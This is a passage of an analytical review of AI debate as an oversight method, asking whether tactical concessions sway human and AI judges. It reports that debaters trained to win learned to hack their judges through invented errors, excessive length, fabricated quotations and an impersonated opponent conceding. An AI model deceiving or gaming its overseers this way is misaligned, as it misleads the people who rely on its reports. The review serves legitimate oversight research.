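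| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the pooled result is statistically significant. In the pooled data, judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when the researchers had altered that side's speeches, and 49.7% of the time when they had altered the opponent's. The 17.2-point gap combines a gain for each side, so the average gain is half of it, or 8.6 points. The researchers' statistical model gives the same figure.

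However, judges chose A in 70.8% of the unaltered debates, so altering A's speeches did not help A, while altering the opponent's speeches gained the opponent 21 points. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so the 70.8% could be off by about ten points in either direction. Still, the manipulations may mainly help a side that is behind.

The longer speeches also contained additional facts from the story, and O'Keefe and Hoeken found that more evidence usually persuades people. A judge who responds to more evidence isn't obviously making a mistake.

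Judges named the culprit only 52% of the time, and they did no better in the unaltered debates (37 of 72), so the manipulations didn't cause the low accuracy. One reason for it may be that the researchers gave both sides scripts with the same number of reasons, which removes the honest debater's usual advantage of having more to say. Accuracy was 63% when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The researchers attribute the gap to speaking order, but each story kept the same order in every version, so this compares two stories with two others, and some stories were harder. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

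### Speeches that had already moved an AI judge

The altered speeches that people saw had been selected for their effect on AI judges. The researchers first showed each altered debate to six AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared each model's verdict with its verdict on the unaltered debate. They kept the altered debate if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again.

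An alteration with no effect could pass this filter by chance. Suppose that three of the six models initially favour each side, and that a useless alteration flips any model's verdict 10% of the time. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the three models opposing the manipulated side switches to it, and a 73% chance that none of the other three switches away. The alteration therefore passes about 20% of the time, so almost any alteration would pass after enough attempts.

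The figure of 8.6 points therefore describes manipulations that had already worked on some AI judge, and probably overstates what jargon or extra length does in general. It may be a fair estimate of the effect of a debater that tests arguments on a model of its judge and keeps the ones that work. Some of the selected speeches worked very well on the AI models. In a story about a stolen school trophy, one jargon-filled version cut the number of models choosing the culprit from five out of six to none. No human judge saw an alteration that had failed the filter, so how much the selection added is unknown.

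After giving a verdict, 55% of judges in altered debates and 49% in unaltered debates said they had noticed biased arguing, so they could barely tell the difference. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen that side less often than other judges (48% against 63%). This resembles the mock trial in which jurors discounted an admission once the prosecutor had called it a trick. But these judges answered after their verdict, and people who have just rejected one side's case are probably readier to call that side biased. The judges who named the manipulated side were also no more accurate than the others, and judges who said they were familiar with a manipulation followed it as often as those who weren't.

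### What the detective debates imply for concession

The Brown researchers didn't include concession among their manipulations, and they told debaters not to "help the other side look reasonable" in rebuttals, which discouraged concessions in every debate. The closest manipulation was anchoring. In the researchers' example speeches for it, the debater grants that the other side's later evidence "deserves consideration, but" insists that the first accusation still stands. This sounds like a concession but admits no particular fact. Anchored speeches also kept repeating the first accusation, so even if the 9.2-point shift is real, it can't be attributed to the polite phrase.

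The experiment makes it more plausible that a credibility tactic could work in a debate, since judges' verdicts changed with the manner of an argument even though an opponent was also arguing. But the researchers kept the opposing speeches fixed, so the opponent could not object to the jargon or the straw man, as a real one could.

Unlike jargon, a concession can also weaken the speaker's case. Suppose that candour gained a debater the same 8.6 points. The mutiny debater who corrects the date of the storm would keep nearly all of that gain. If nobody else was going to mention that the fuel gauge was near empty, the mutiny debater who admits it would lose 25 points and recover about a third of them through candour.

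About 75 judges saw each manipulation, too few to reliably detect an 8.6-point shift. An experiment on concession alone, with the same design, would need roughly 250 judges for an 80% chance of detecting a shift that size, and would not be expensive.

### Human judges who learned from debate

The experiments by Carro and colleagues were more encouraging about human judges. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of at most 100 words. The ten debate topics included the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate.

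The 507 human judges were spread over five experiments, and the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one of them, in which 38 of 92 judges were correct before the debate and 53 after it. The increase is statistically significant, but what it means depends on why the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. If they held real misconceptions, the debate corrected some of them. If they had just guessed badly, guessing again would have brought them back to about 50% without any debate, and would produce 53 or more correct answers about one time in eleven. In consultancy, where accuracy barely changed, the judges had started at 51%, so the two groups didn't have the same room to improve.

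Combining several people's verdicts after the debate was more accurate than relying on one person's. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in that analysis.

In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side. Weighting votes by confidence could therefore backfire when a debater knows how to make judges feel sure. A disarming admission might have that effect, though neither experiment tested this.

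Claude Opus 4.5 may tend to concede small points, but both debaters would have shared that tendency. The experiment is therefore some evidence that people can learn from such debates as they naturally occur. It didn't test a debater that has learned to concede only when doing so helps it win.

### AI judges and their shared mistakes

AI judges, by contrast, often knew the answer before reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading them. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that just missed statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge who knows the subject has little to learn from a debate, and these declines show that reading one can also lead a judge to abandon a correct answer.

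Carro and colleagues also assigned AI judges an initial general belief about the topic, which was sometimes true and sometimes false. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate moved judges closer to their assigned beliefs. Accuracy rose slightly from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges given the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief. The researchers told judges to argue from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, so some of these differences may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

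Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge that alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer abandoned it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, and this difference was clearer with seven judges than with three. If one copy of a model gives a concession too much weight, the other copies probably will too, and a vote among them won't remove the error.

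### Mistaking a concession for a change of sides

An AI judge could also misunderstand what a conceding debater is arguing for. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a benchmark built from Kialo, a website where users list arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o expanded 762 of these short arguments into 3,810 paragraphs in the style of Reddit comments. In one task, a model read a text made of several paragraphs on the same topic, some in favour and some against, and had to say which side the whole text favoured. The correct answer was the side with more paragraphs.

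GPT-4o did best of the twelve models, with 76.4% correct on 500 texts, while people scored 85.6%. All twelve models misread the same 34 texts, and Nie and colleagues found that 20 of these (59%) clearly conceded a point and then argued the opposite. Some texts about cannabis, for example, conceded health risks or possibly high taxes, then argued for legalisation because it would undercut the black market and reduce imprisonment. Models often classed these texts as opposed to legalisation. The proposed explanation is that an opening such as "while" or "although" biases a model toward the side that the writer is about to reject.

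That explanation is plausible, but the 59% figure doesn't establish it, because it covers only the failures. If the same pattern was just as common in texts that the models read correctly, it wasn't what misled them. It could easily have been common, because GPT-4o often writes this way. One of its paragraphs argued that DC Comics has better characters than Marvel, but began by granting that Marvel might be better at stories about teams. If 30% of paragraphs open with such a concession and a text contains five paragraphs, 83% of texts will include at least one. The models also had to count the paragraphs on each side, and they could have miscounted for reasons unrelated to concession.

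A debate judge is less likely to make this mistake, because the rules assign each debater an answer to defend. The mutiny debater who begins "I grant that the gauge was near empty" is clearly still arguing for the mutiny. The judge could still make a weaker form of the error by giving the conceded fact more weight than the rebuttal that follows. The models in the benchmark were also modest by the standards of late 2026 (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and a stronger judge may easily follow the move from concession to rebuttal.

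### Credibility signals in human and machine judgments

Chen and colleagues asked eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, whether each of a set of ChangeMyView replies would change the poster's mind, then compared the answers with what the posters had done. Agreement was slight, and the best model scored 0.178 (where 1 is perfect). The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so even a panel of different models may share some errors.

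Another model labelled each reply according to whether it appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. People and models responded differently to some combinations.

| Appeals in the reply | Replies that persuaded people | Replies that persuaded models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility alone | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Emotion alone | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility and emotion | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Logic, credibility and emotion | 57.1% | 65.9% |

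Chen and colleagues conclude that models overweight credibility and underweight emotion compared with people, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only about a dozen replies relied on credibility alone, and they persuaded people and models about equally. At most 1.5% of replies combined credibility with emotion but not logic. Replies that combined all three were common enough to measure well, but the comparison doesn't adjust for length, and replies with more kinds of appeal may be longer.

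These figures come from models that answered as if they were the poster. When the models instead predicted, as outside observers, whether the poster would be persuaded, every combination of appeals became less effective. Replies that included logic lost between 23.5 and 26 points, so those using all three appeals would have persuaded the models about 40% to 42% of the time, well below the human figure. A debate judge is closer to an observer than to someone defending their own opinion. But the ranking of the appeals stayed much the same, and observers still favoured replies that combined all three over replies that used logic alone.

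In this study, credibility meant personal experience, professional expertise or a reference to an authority. It did not include concession, which may work differently. A nurse who mentions twenty years on a ward gives the reader a reason to believe her claims about hospitals, while the mutiny debater who corrects the date of the storm offers only a hint about its character. Models that give too much weight to credentials may or may not do the same with candour.

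Models also favoured replies that shared more vocabulary with the original post, while people favoured replies that introduced something new. A concession repeats part of the other side's argument, so an AI judge might favour it slightly. But the study measured overlap with the reader's own post, and a debate judge hasn't written one, so the preference may not carry over to debate.

### Errors that pull in opposite directions

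If a judge gives a debater too much credit for candour, conceding helps. If the judge takes the concession as a sign that the debater is giving up, or dwells on the conceded fact and neglects the rebuttal, conceding hurts. The net effect depends on how often the judge makes each mistake. Let $w_c$ be the debater's chance of winning when the judge understands the concession and credits it, $w_m$ its chance when the judge misreads the concession, and $m$ the probability of a misreading. The debater's overall chance of winning is then

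$$(1-m)\,w_c + m\,w_m$$

Suppose the mutiny debater would win half the time without conceding anything, and that a correction raises this to 59% if the judge credits it but lowers it to 20% if the judge misreads it. Correcting the date of the storm then helps the debater unless the judge misreads the correction more than 23% of the time. A strong judge who knows which answer each debater is defending would probably misread a simple correction much less often than that, but the same correction could lose the debate with a weak judge. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured any of the three for concessions in an AI debate.

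A judge who misreads concessions will also penalise an honest debater, such as when the fuel debater truthfully agrees that the crew had quarrelled with the captain. Such a judge therefore cannot discourage tactical concessions without discouraging sincere ones as well.

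## Debaters trained to win and whether training teaches concession

Training that rewards winning should make debaters concede more often if admissions help them win and less often if admissions hurt, without anyone programming the tactic. The training experiments are direct evidence about AI debate, unlike most of the evidence from persuasion research and mock trials, but they weren't designed to study concession. Their clearest finding about it concerns critics that agreed with their opponent outright, and the effect of training on smaller admissions has to be inferred from how the reward works.

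### How models concede before debate training

Training can only strengthen something that a model already does at least occasionally, so it matters how models start out. *Argument Collapse* gives some idea of this, though only by analogy, because it studied essays. It gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the questions from 195 New York Times debates and 61 Boston Review forums, and compared the models' essays with the original human contributions. Another model labelled each paragraph by its role in the argument. A paragraph counted as a concession if it granted that an opposing concern had real force without then arguing against it.

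The study's tables show what followed a concession but not how many paragraphs were concessions, so they don't provide an overall rate.

| Pattern | People, New York Times | Models, New York Times | People, Boston Review | Models, Boston Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession, then support for the writer's case | 47.1% | 40.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| Concession, then a proposal | 14.6% | 28.5% | 9.3% | 11.7% |
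| Thesis, support and rebuttal in a row, per 100 runs of three paragraphs | 2.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The last row is the closest to a refutational two-sided message, and models used that sequence about three times as often as people. However, the labels are rough. The labelling model matched the researchers' agreed labels on only 51.3% of 83 sampled paragraphs, although a paragraph could have several labels and all of them had to be right to count as a match.

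The models also took milder positions. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of their essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the excess, as did two of the nine human writers. This argument is labelled "concede basic hygiene, prescribe moderation" in the study, but the concession isn't tactical, because a writer who is free to choose a moderate conclusion isn't defending a more extreme one. A debater with an assigned answer can't choose its conclusion, so the same habit would lead it either to concede details or to abandon its answer.

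General training may have encouraged this habit. Two of the study's evaluators were reward models, which are trained on people's preferences between answers to score text. Both scored the model's essay higher than a human essay with the same main argument in every debate compared. The essays differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the concessions raised the scores.

### A critic that stopped agreeing

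Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence on how debate training affects concession. They trained a single model in two roles, using maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. As the generator, the model wrote a solution, and as the critic, it read the solution and argued to the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. Its eight votes determined the generator's share of the reward, $r$, and the critic received $1-r$.

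On problems held back from training, the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when a program that had access to the right answers set the reward. Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the lowest and highest figures. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that, with a critic, accuracy held up after its peak. Without one, the generator learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

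The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training. These concessions were cases of abandonment, since the critic's only position was that the answer was wrong. Its standard prompt asked for such concessions, calling the critic an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm correct solutions and to attack only an error that changed the final answer. An alternative prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If the critic couldn't find an error, this prompt told it to point the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

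Kenton and colleagues report that training produced the same nitpicking critic under both prompts. They base this on reading transcripts, partly with automated help, and give no counts of concessions. Only one of the four debate runs behind the accuracy figures used the alternative prompt. The finding is still easy to believe, because the reward gave the critic no reason to agree. A critic that confirms a solution can expect the judge to vote for the generator, so it earns about zero. A spurious objection that wins one vote in eight earns 0.125. The reward doesn't penalize false objections, so confirming the solution is the worse choice even when the critic is sure the solution is correct. At peak accuracy about three-quarters of the solutions were correct, so a critic that always told the truth would have conceded most of its debates.

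In another experiment, the prompt told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. At first the critic sometimes endorsed obviously flawed maths, but the reward also removed this dishonest agreement. Later, with a weakened judge, the critic routinely invented errors.

The critic probably stopped agreeing because of its reward, not because it couldn't recognise a correct solution. When the researchers froze the generator and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so reasonably well. Rewarding it for leading the judge to the right verdict gave it a reason to confirm correct solutions, but progress was slow, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its first assessment. This reward also requires known answers, while debate is meant for questions whose answers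 nobody knows. Early experiments that allowed draws, which also reduce the penalty for agreeing, did no better than training without a critic.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer speeches and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless rules like these restrict them. They acknowledge that a short speech may leave a critic unable to explain a subtle error.

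### The critic in the sample debates

Three of the sample transcripts include a critique, and none of these critiques contains a partial concession. In one, the generator had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers and assumed that a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic correctly objected that it couldn't, and the judge ruled against the generator. The critic didn't acknowledge that the bound itself was valid, though doing so wouldn't have weakened its objection.

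In another example, the generator correctly found that $x$ must be 64 or 1/4. The critic called the solution wrong, accused the generator of contradicting itself, and finally complained that it hadn't shown these to be the only possible values. This last complaint didn't dispute either value, so the critic came close to conceding both. Openly conceding them might have made its objection sound more careful, but would also have confirmed most of the generator's answer. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

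In the remaining debate, the critic asked the judge to look closely at a derivative, much as the alternative prompt advises, but didn't name an error. The generator was allowed a reply and called the criticism "baseless". Its prompt had told it to try its hardest to argue against the critique, but the derivative was correct, so it had nothing to concede.

Three chosen examples can't show how rare partial concessions were. Both prompts also discouraged them by instructing the critic to find a single error that changed the outcome and to avoid minor issues. The standard prompt also instructed the critic to stop once it had made its point. A critic that followed these instructions would leave out a remark like the mutiny debater's correction about the storm.

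A generator trained without a critic learned to invent concessions from its opponent. In one transcript, it gave a wrong answer to a counting problem about letters in a secretary's in-tray and included made-up comments from the absent critic, whom the researchers had named Bob: "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through this training, about 90% of solutions impersonated either the critic or the judge. The transcript doesn't prove that the invented concession swayed the judge, because the solution also kept insisting that it was correct, but Kenton and colleagues associate impersonation with high reward for wrong answers. The generator trained against a real critic didn't show the same behaviour late in training, perhaps because a real critic can contradict an invented one.

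The critic also swayed a weaker judge easily, and mainly through bluffs rather than candour. The researchers had turned off this judge's hidden reasoning and kept its replies under fifty words. The critic made up quotations, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals. When the generator had a chance to reply, its reply became just as aggressive. In that set-up, training favoured forceful accusation over any attempt to look fair.

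### Other ways of training and selecting debaters

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment on easier maths problems. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. Wells and colleagues point out that debate training updates the debaters but not the judge, so one might expect strong debaters to find ways to exploit a weaker judge.

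Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difference in difficulty helps explain the different results. The model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems and judge most of the solutions, so the researchers had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Whatever the reason, critics in both experiments learned to raise unsound objections. Neither result rules out that a critic could gain something from granting a true point.

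Assigning answers tests that better because debaters can't agree outright. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and each debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. They used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. Unlike earlier attempts to train debaters, this one significantly improved judges' accuracy.

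The improvement in accuracy is indirect evidence about concession. Any concession tactics the trained debaters may have learned can't have helped wrong answers enough to cancel the other benefits of training. But they could have helped wrong answers a little without the overall accuracy figure showing it. Checking for this would require comparing how often debaters conceded before and after training, separately for right and wrong answers.

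Debate can also be set up so that a critic can agree without losing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. Both could win or both could lose. The researchers didn't train the models, so the experiment shows the value of an honest critic and not what a critic would learn from training. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the proposer, and rejected correct answers about as often.

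Rewarding both debaters in training would bring back the risk of collusion that led Irving and colleagues to reject the idea. A critic that wins by agreeing whenever the judge will accept the answer has little reason to look for errors the judge would miss.

Judges in the two pairings that didn't improve were tens of percentage points less likely to check the answer themselves once a critic had spoken. They treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify. Such a judge seems the most likely to reward a concession, because it relies on the speakers' reliability instead of checking their claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added a maths task and concluded that debate helps when the judge's capability is above a threshold. If judges below the threshold tend to treat speeches as testimony, concession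 tactics should work best on the judges that debate helps least.

In the proposer–critic experiment, rebuttals also made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, and most of the benefit came from the critic's first speech. Debaters usually concede points in their replies, so this result suggests they have less to gain from conceding. But the experiment measured judges' accuracy, and replies can win votes for both right and wrong answers without changing accuracy.

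In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) replaced training with a method that takes less compute, generating several candidate outputs and using the judge to select among them. Optimizing the proposer against an unchanging critic worked about as well as optimizing both sides. Where selection led debaters to exploit the judge, adding rounds of debate reduced the exploitation.

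The same method would make it easy to study concessions. If 30% of a debater's candidate speeches contain a concession, but 45% of the speeches the judge selects do, the judge favours speeches with concessions. Comparing this difference for right and wrong answers would show which side benefits. To test the effect of the concession itself, researchers could add or delete it while keeping the rest of the speech the same.

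### When a reward would reinforce concession

The rest of this section is inference from the way such rewards work. Suppose that a debater's only choice is whether to include a concession, and that it does so in a fraction $p$ of its speeches. Let $R_c$ be its average reward with a concession and $R_n$ its average reward without one. Under the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model in whatever direction raises its average reward, the average change in the log-odds of conceding is

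$$\Delta \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(R_c - R_n)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The debater concedes more often if concessions earn more than the alternative, whether or not its answer is right. The change is also slow when concessions are rare. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 if 30% of speeches contain one and about 0.01 if 1% do, so for the same difference in reward the debater learns about 21 times faster in the first case.

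This may explain the missing partial concessions in the maths debates. If the prompts kept such concessions close to zero at the start, training hardly ever had one to reward. Their absence would then be weak evidence of how the judge would have responded. Debaters that begin with the essay-writing habits in *Argument Collapse* would give training many more concessions to reward.

The difference $R_c - R_n$ depends on how much credit the judge gives for candour, how much the admitted fact hurts, and how much the debater could have done with the same words. The last of these matters more in shorter speeches. The mutiny debater's correction about the storm, up to "My opponent was right about that", takes 32 words, which is about a fifth of a 150-word speech, a third of a 100-word speech and nearly two-thirds of a 50-word speech. A ten-word version, "I misdated the storm; it struck on the third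 night", loses most of the show of candour. Giving more evidence was one of the few dependable choices in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, so a debater with little space should usually use it for evidence.

With no word limit, a debater can concede a point without losing space for its own arguments, and a judge that favours longer speeches might even reward the extra words. The limits that stopped the critic from winning by length therefore probably discourage tactical concession too. Kenton and colleagues hope to relax these limits so that critics can explain more, and doing so could make concession more attractive.

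Averaging the judge's votes, by contrast, lets training reward a concession even when it doesn't change the verdict. Suppose a concession raises the debater's chance of winning each vote from 10% to 15%. The debater still loses nearly every debate by majority, but its average reward rises by 0.05. Over enough debates, training could respond to a gain in credibility too small for the experiments with human judges to detect.

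A critic's concession can help or mislead the judge. Admitting that most of a solution is correct narrows the attack, which helps the judge find a real error but could also make a made-up objection sound considered. Kenton and colleagues' prompt warned the judge that the critic is "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". That warning gives the judge reason to distrust the critic, so the critic has more credibility to gain by conceding. The generator has fewer opportunities to concede. In the two-speech version it speaks first and can't answer the critic. When it does get a reply, it can admit a harmless slip and still defend its final answer, since the judge decides only whether that answer is correct.

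A zero-sum reward therefore penalizes a critic for confirming a correct solution, which is the concession that would help the judge most. It doesn't penalize a debater for conceding a minor point to gain the judge's trust. Training could remove honest agreement and leave tactical concessions in place, or even strengthen them.

A fixed judge makes this more likely because it can't learn to discount concessions once advocates start copying them. Only the opponent could reduce the credit the judge gives, by learning to argue that a concession is irrelevant. If the critic speaks last, the generator has no chance to do this. Giving the generator a reply would help, although it could also use the reply to make tactical concessions of its own.

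Training could also teach a model to concede more when its answer is wrong. The critic in the maths experiment could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so a debater may well have some idea whether its own side is right. A debater with strong evidence would do better to present that evidence, while one without it might gain more from looking fair. If the model learned this in training, a fixed judge that took concessions as a sign of honesty would favour the wrong answer, even if both debaters were copies of the same model.

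## Fact-checking and judging rules that could discount concessions

Conceding a point to earn trust works only if the judge then trusts the debater on claims the judge can't check. In one experiment with AI debaters, giving judges a way to check some claims made them worse at judging, even though it should weaken the tactic.

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and collected 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a league called the Ossene Compact. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened the league, because the league learned to smelt iron while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposing answers over three rounds. The judge, either a third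 copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. It could send some of the debaters' statements to an "oracle", another copy of the large model, which had the description and reported whether it supported, contradicted or didn't address each statement.

| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, large judge | Dishonest debater's wins, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
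| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With two checks, each judge's failure rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than with none. The large judge would give about 30 wrong verdicts in 318 debates instead of 6. The increase for the small judge is less certain because each question supplied three debates, which were not independent. The perfect score with twenty checks comes from only 39 debates. A judge with no checks would have made fewer than one mistake on average in those debates, so the score doesn't show that twenty checks are better than none.

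The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the large judge's cases, the oracle had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". In about 80% of the small judge's cases, the judge had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and, when the oracle confirmed it, concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

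In this AI debate evidence, harmless true statements from the dishonest debater helped it win, which is the closest anyone has come to observing the effect a tactical concession is supposed to have. But the statements weren't concessions, because the dishonest debater offered them in support of its answer. The reassurance also came from the oracle, not from any sign of candour.

The reason for the judge's mistake also matters. The judge may have thought that a debater who gets one fact right is probably right about the rest, which is the inference a conceding debater hopes for. Or it may have mistaken the irrelevant fact for evidence. A debater can't gain from a concession in this second way, because a conceded point clearly doesn't support their case. If most of the failures were mistakes about relevance, we can learn much less from them about concession.

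### Asking what the conceded point changes

A check is most useful when its result depends on which answer is right. If the judge in the captain example can check only one statement, checking the date of the storm would not help, because the story could give the same date whether the captain feared a mutiny or ran out of fuel. It would be much better to check whether a fuel depot lay half a day ahead.

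The judge can apply the same test to a concession by asking whether granting the conceded point would change its verdict. Granting that the storm struck on the third night would not change the verdict, so the mutiny debater gets no credit for the correction. A nearly empty fuel gauge makes a mutiny less likely, so the judge counts that point against the mutiny debater.

The rule also removes any reward for sincerity. If the fuel debater volunteers that the crew had quarrelled with the captain, the judge counts this as modest evidence of mutiny and gives the debater no credit for admitting it, so an honest debater who wants to win will keep quiet. This does little harm if the mutiny debater can quote the quarrel, but if only the fuel debater noticed it, the judge may never learn of it.

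No one has tried the rule, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* offers some indirect support. Of the people who judged its detective debates, 2 of the 8 who decided based on inconsistencies chose the manipulated side, compared with 119 of the other 188. In a random group of eight drawn from all the judges, two or fewer would have chosen that side about 4% of the time, and this was one of several comparisons. Similarly, 9 of the 19 people who mentioned a flaw in the reasoning chose the manipulated side, compared with 104 of the 162 who mentioned neither a flaw nor a bias. Following the logic may protect judges, but people who have already rejected a side are also more likely to look for flaws in its argument.

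A stricter version of the rule requires the conceding debater to state how the conceded point affects the question. The mutiny debater would have to write something like "I misdated the storm, and the date has no bearing on why the captain turned back." The judge then doesn't have to guess how much the admission matters. If the debater says the same about an empty gauge, that claim is false, and the fuel debater can refute it.

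An honest debater has to use some words to meet the requirement, and may find it hard to meet when they don't know how much a point matters. The requirement may also help a skilled dishonest debater, because someone who must explain an awkward fact will usually try to explain it away, as in the more persuasive two-sided messages. The rule therefore works better for minor concessions than for damaging ones.

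### Letting the opponent object

The opponent could instead flag a concession as immaterial, and the judge would then give it no weight unless the conceding debater showed why it mattered. The evidence for this rule is an analogy to the mock trial in which the prosecutor called an admission a ploy. Debaters could also misuse the flag, since critics trained in debate have learned to raise unsound objections. A dishonest debater could flag the honest debater's most important admissions as easily as the honest debater flags trivial ones.

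*Recursive debate* could help keep the flag from being misused. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes recursive debates as ones in which the debaters split a complex problem into simpler subproblems. A flag could open a short debate on a single question, such as whether it matters which night the storm struck. If the mutiny debater agrees that it doesn't, the correction counts for nothing. If the mutiny debater says that it does, that debater must explain how, which gives the fuel debater something to attack. A debater who raised an unfair flag would likewise have to defend it.

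Each flag uses up words, though. A dishonest debater could scatter small admissions through its speeches and force its opponent to choose between flagging them and presenting evidence. A standard one-word flag that didn't count towards the word limit would help, but arguing over a disputed flag would still use up words.

### Scoring claims separately and ignoring fairness

The judge could also score each claim on its own support. The mutiny debater's claim that the crew answered to the first mate would then get the score its evidence earns, whatever the debater had conceded about the storm. This would prevent a debater from conceding a minor point to gain trust for other claims. An honest debater would lose only the benefit of a good reputation. But if careful debaters do concede more often than careless ones, a judge who ignores concessions also ignores evidence about which debater is more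 reliable.

The fact-checking experiment shows how this rule could fail. Suppose the mutiny debater makes five claims: four are true but trivial, and the fifth, about the crew, is unsupported. The fuel debater makes two claims, one a decisive quotation and the other unsupported. A judge who compared the share of supported claims would prefer the mutiny debater by 80% to 50%. The scores are useful only if the judge also weighs how much each claim bears on the answer, using the test of whether it would change the verdict.

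The simplest rule is to tell the judge to give no credit for fairness. If the judge obeyed, no concession could win undeserved trust, and the honest debater would lose only the credit for its own sincere admissions. But the rule may be hard to obey. In the detective debates, the 13 people whose explanations alluded to a bias sided with the manipulated debater 62% of the time, compared with 64% among people who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw. A judge might also overcorrect and treat every concession as a trick, as the attentive mock jurors may have done, and honest debaters would then lose by admitting true things.

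Another approach is to change the debate's norms so that conceding a point is no longer a sign of fairness. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests letting the judge and debaters set norms, such as penalising lies and mistakes as heavily as possible or requiring a response to every claim. The second norm would make debaters concede whatever they couldn't rebut, and judges can learn little about a debater's character from a concession that everybody has to make, as may already be the case on ChangeMyView.

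A heavy penalty for mistakes would discourage the mutiny debater's tactic, because correcting the date of the storm means admitting to a false statement. It would also give an honest debater a reason to hide its own errors. A lighter penalty for errors that a debater corrects itself would preserve some reason to admit them, but it would also make trivial corrections attractive again as a tactic.

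### Deciding only with sufficient reason

These rules all tell the judge how to treat a concession. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic and New York University, proposed a more general standard in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The judge reports a confidence in one of two answers, and should move far from 50-50 only when it has a "fully satisfactory reason" to believe that answer. Even if one debater was clearer, more cooperative and better at answering the other, the judge should say 50-50 if the case for that debater's answer isn't complete. Bowman prefers that many debates end without an answer, provided the answers judges do give are right.

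Under this standard, a tactical concession can achieve little. However fair the mutiny debater seems, nothing in the story establishes that the crew answered to the mate, so the judge stays at 50-50. The standard also affects training, because Bowman's debaters are rewarded according to the judge's confidence. When the judge stays at 50-50, they don't get the small rewards for seeming candid that training could build on.

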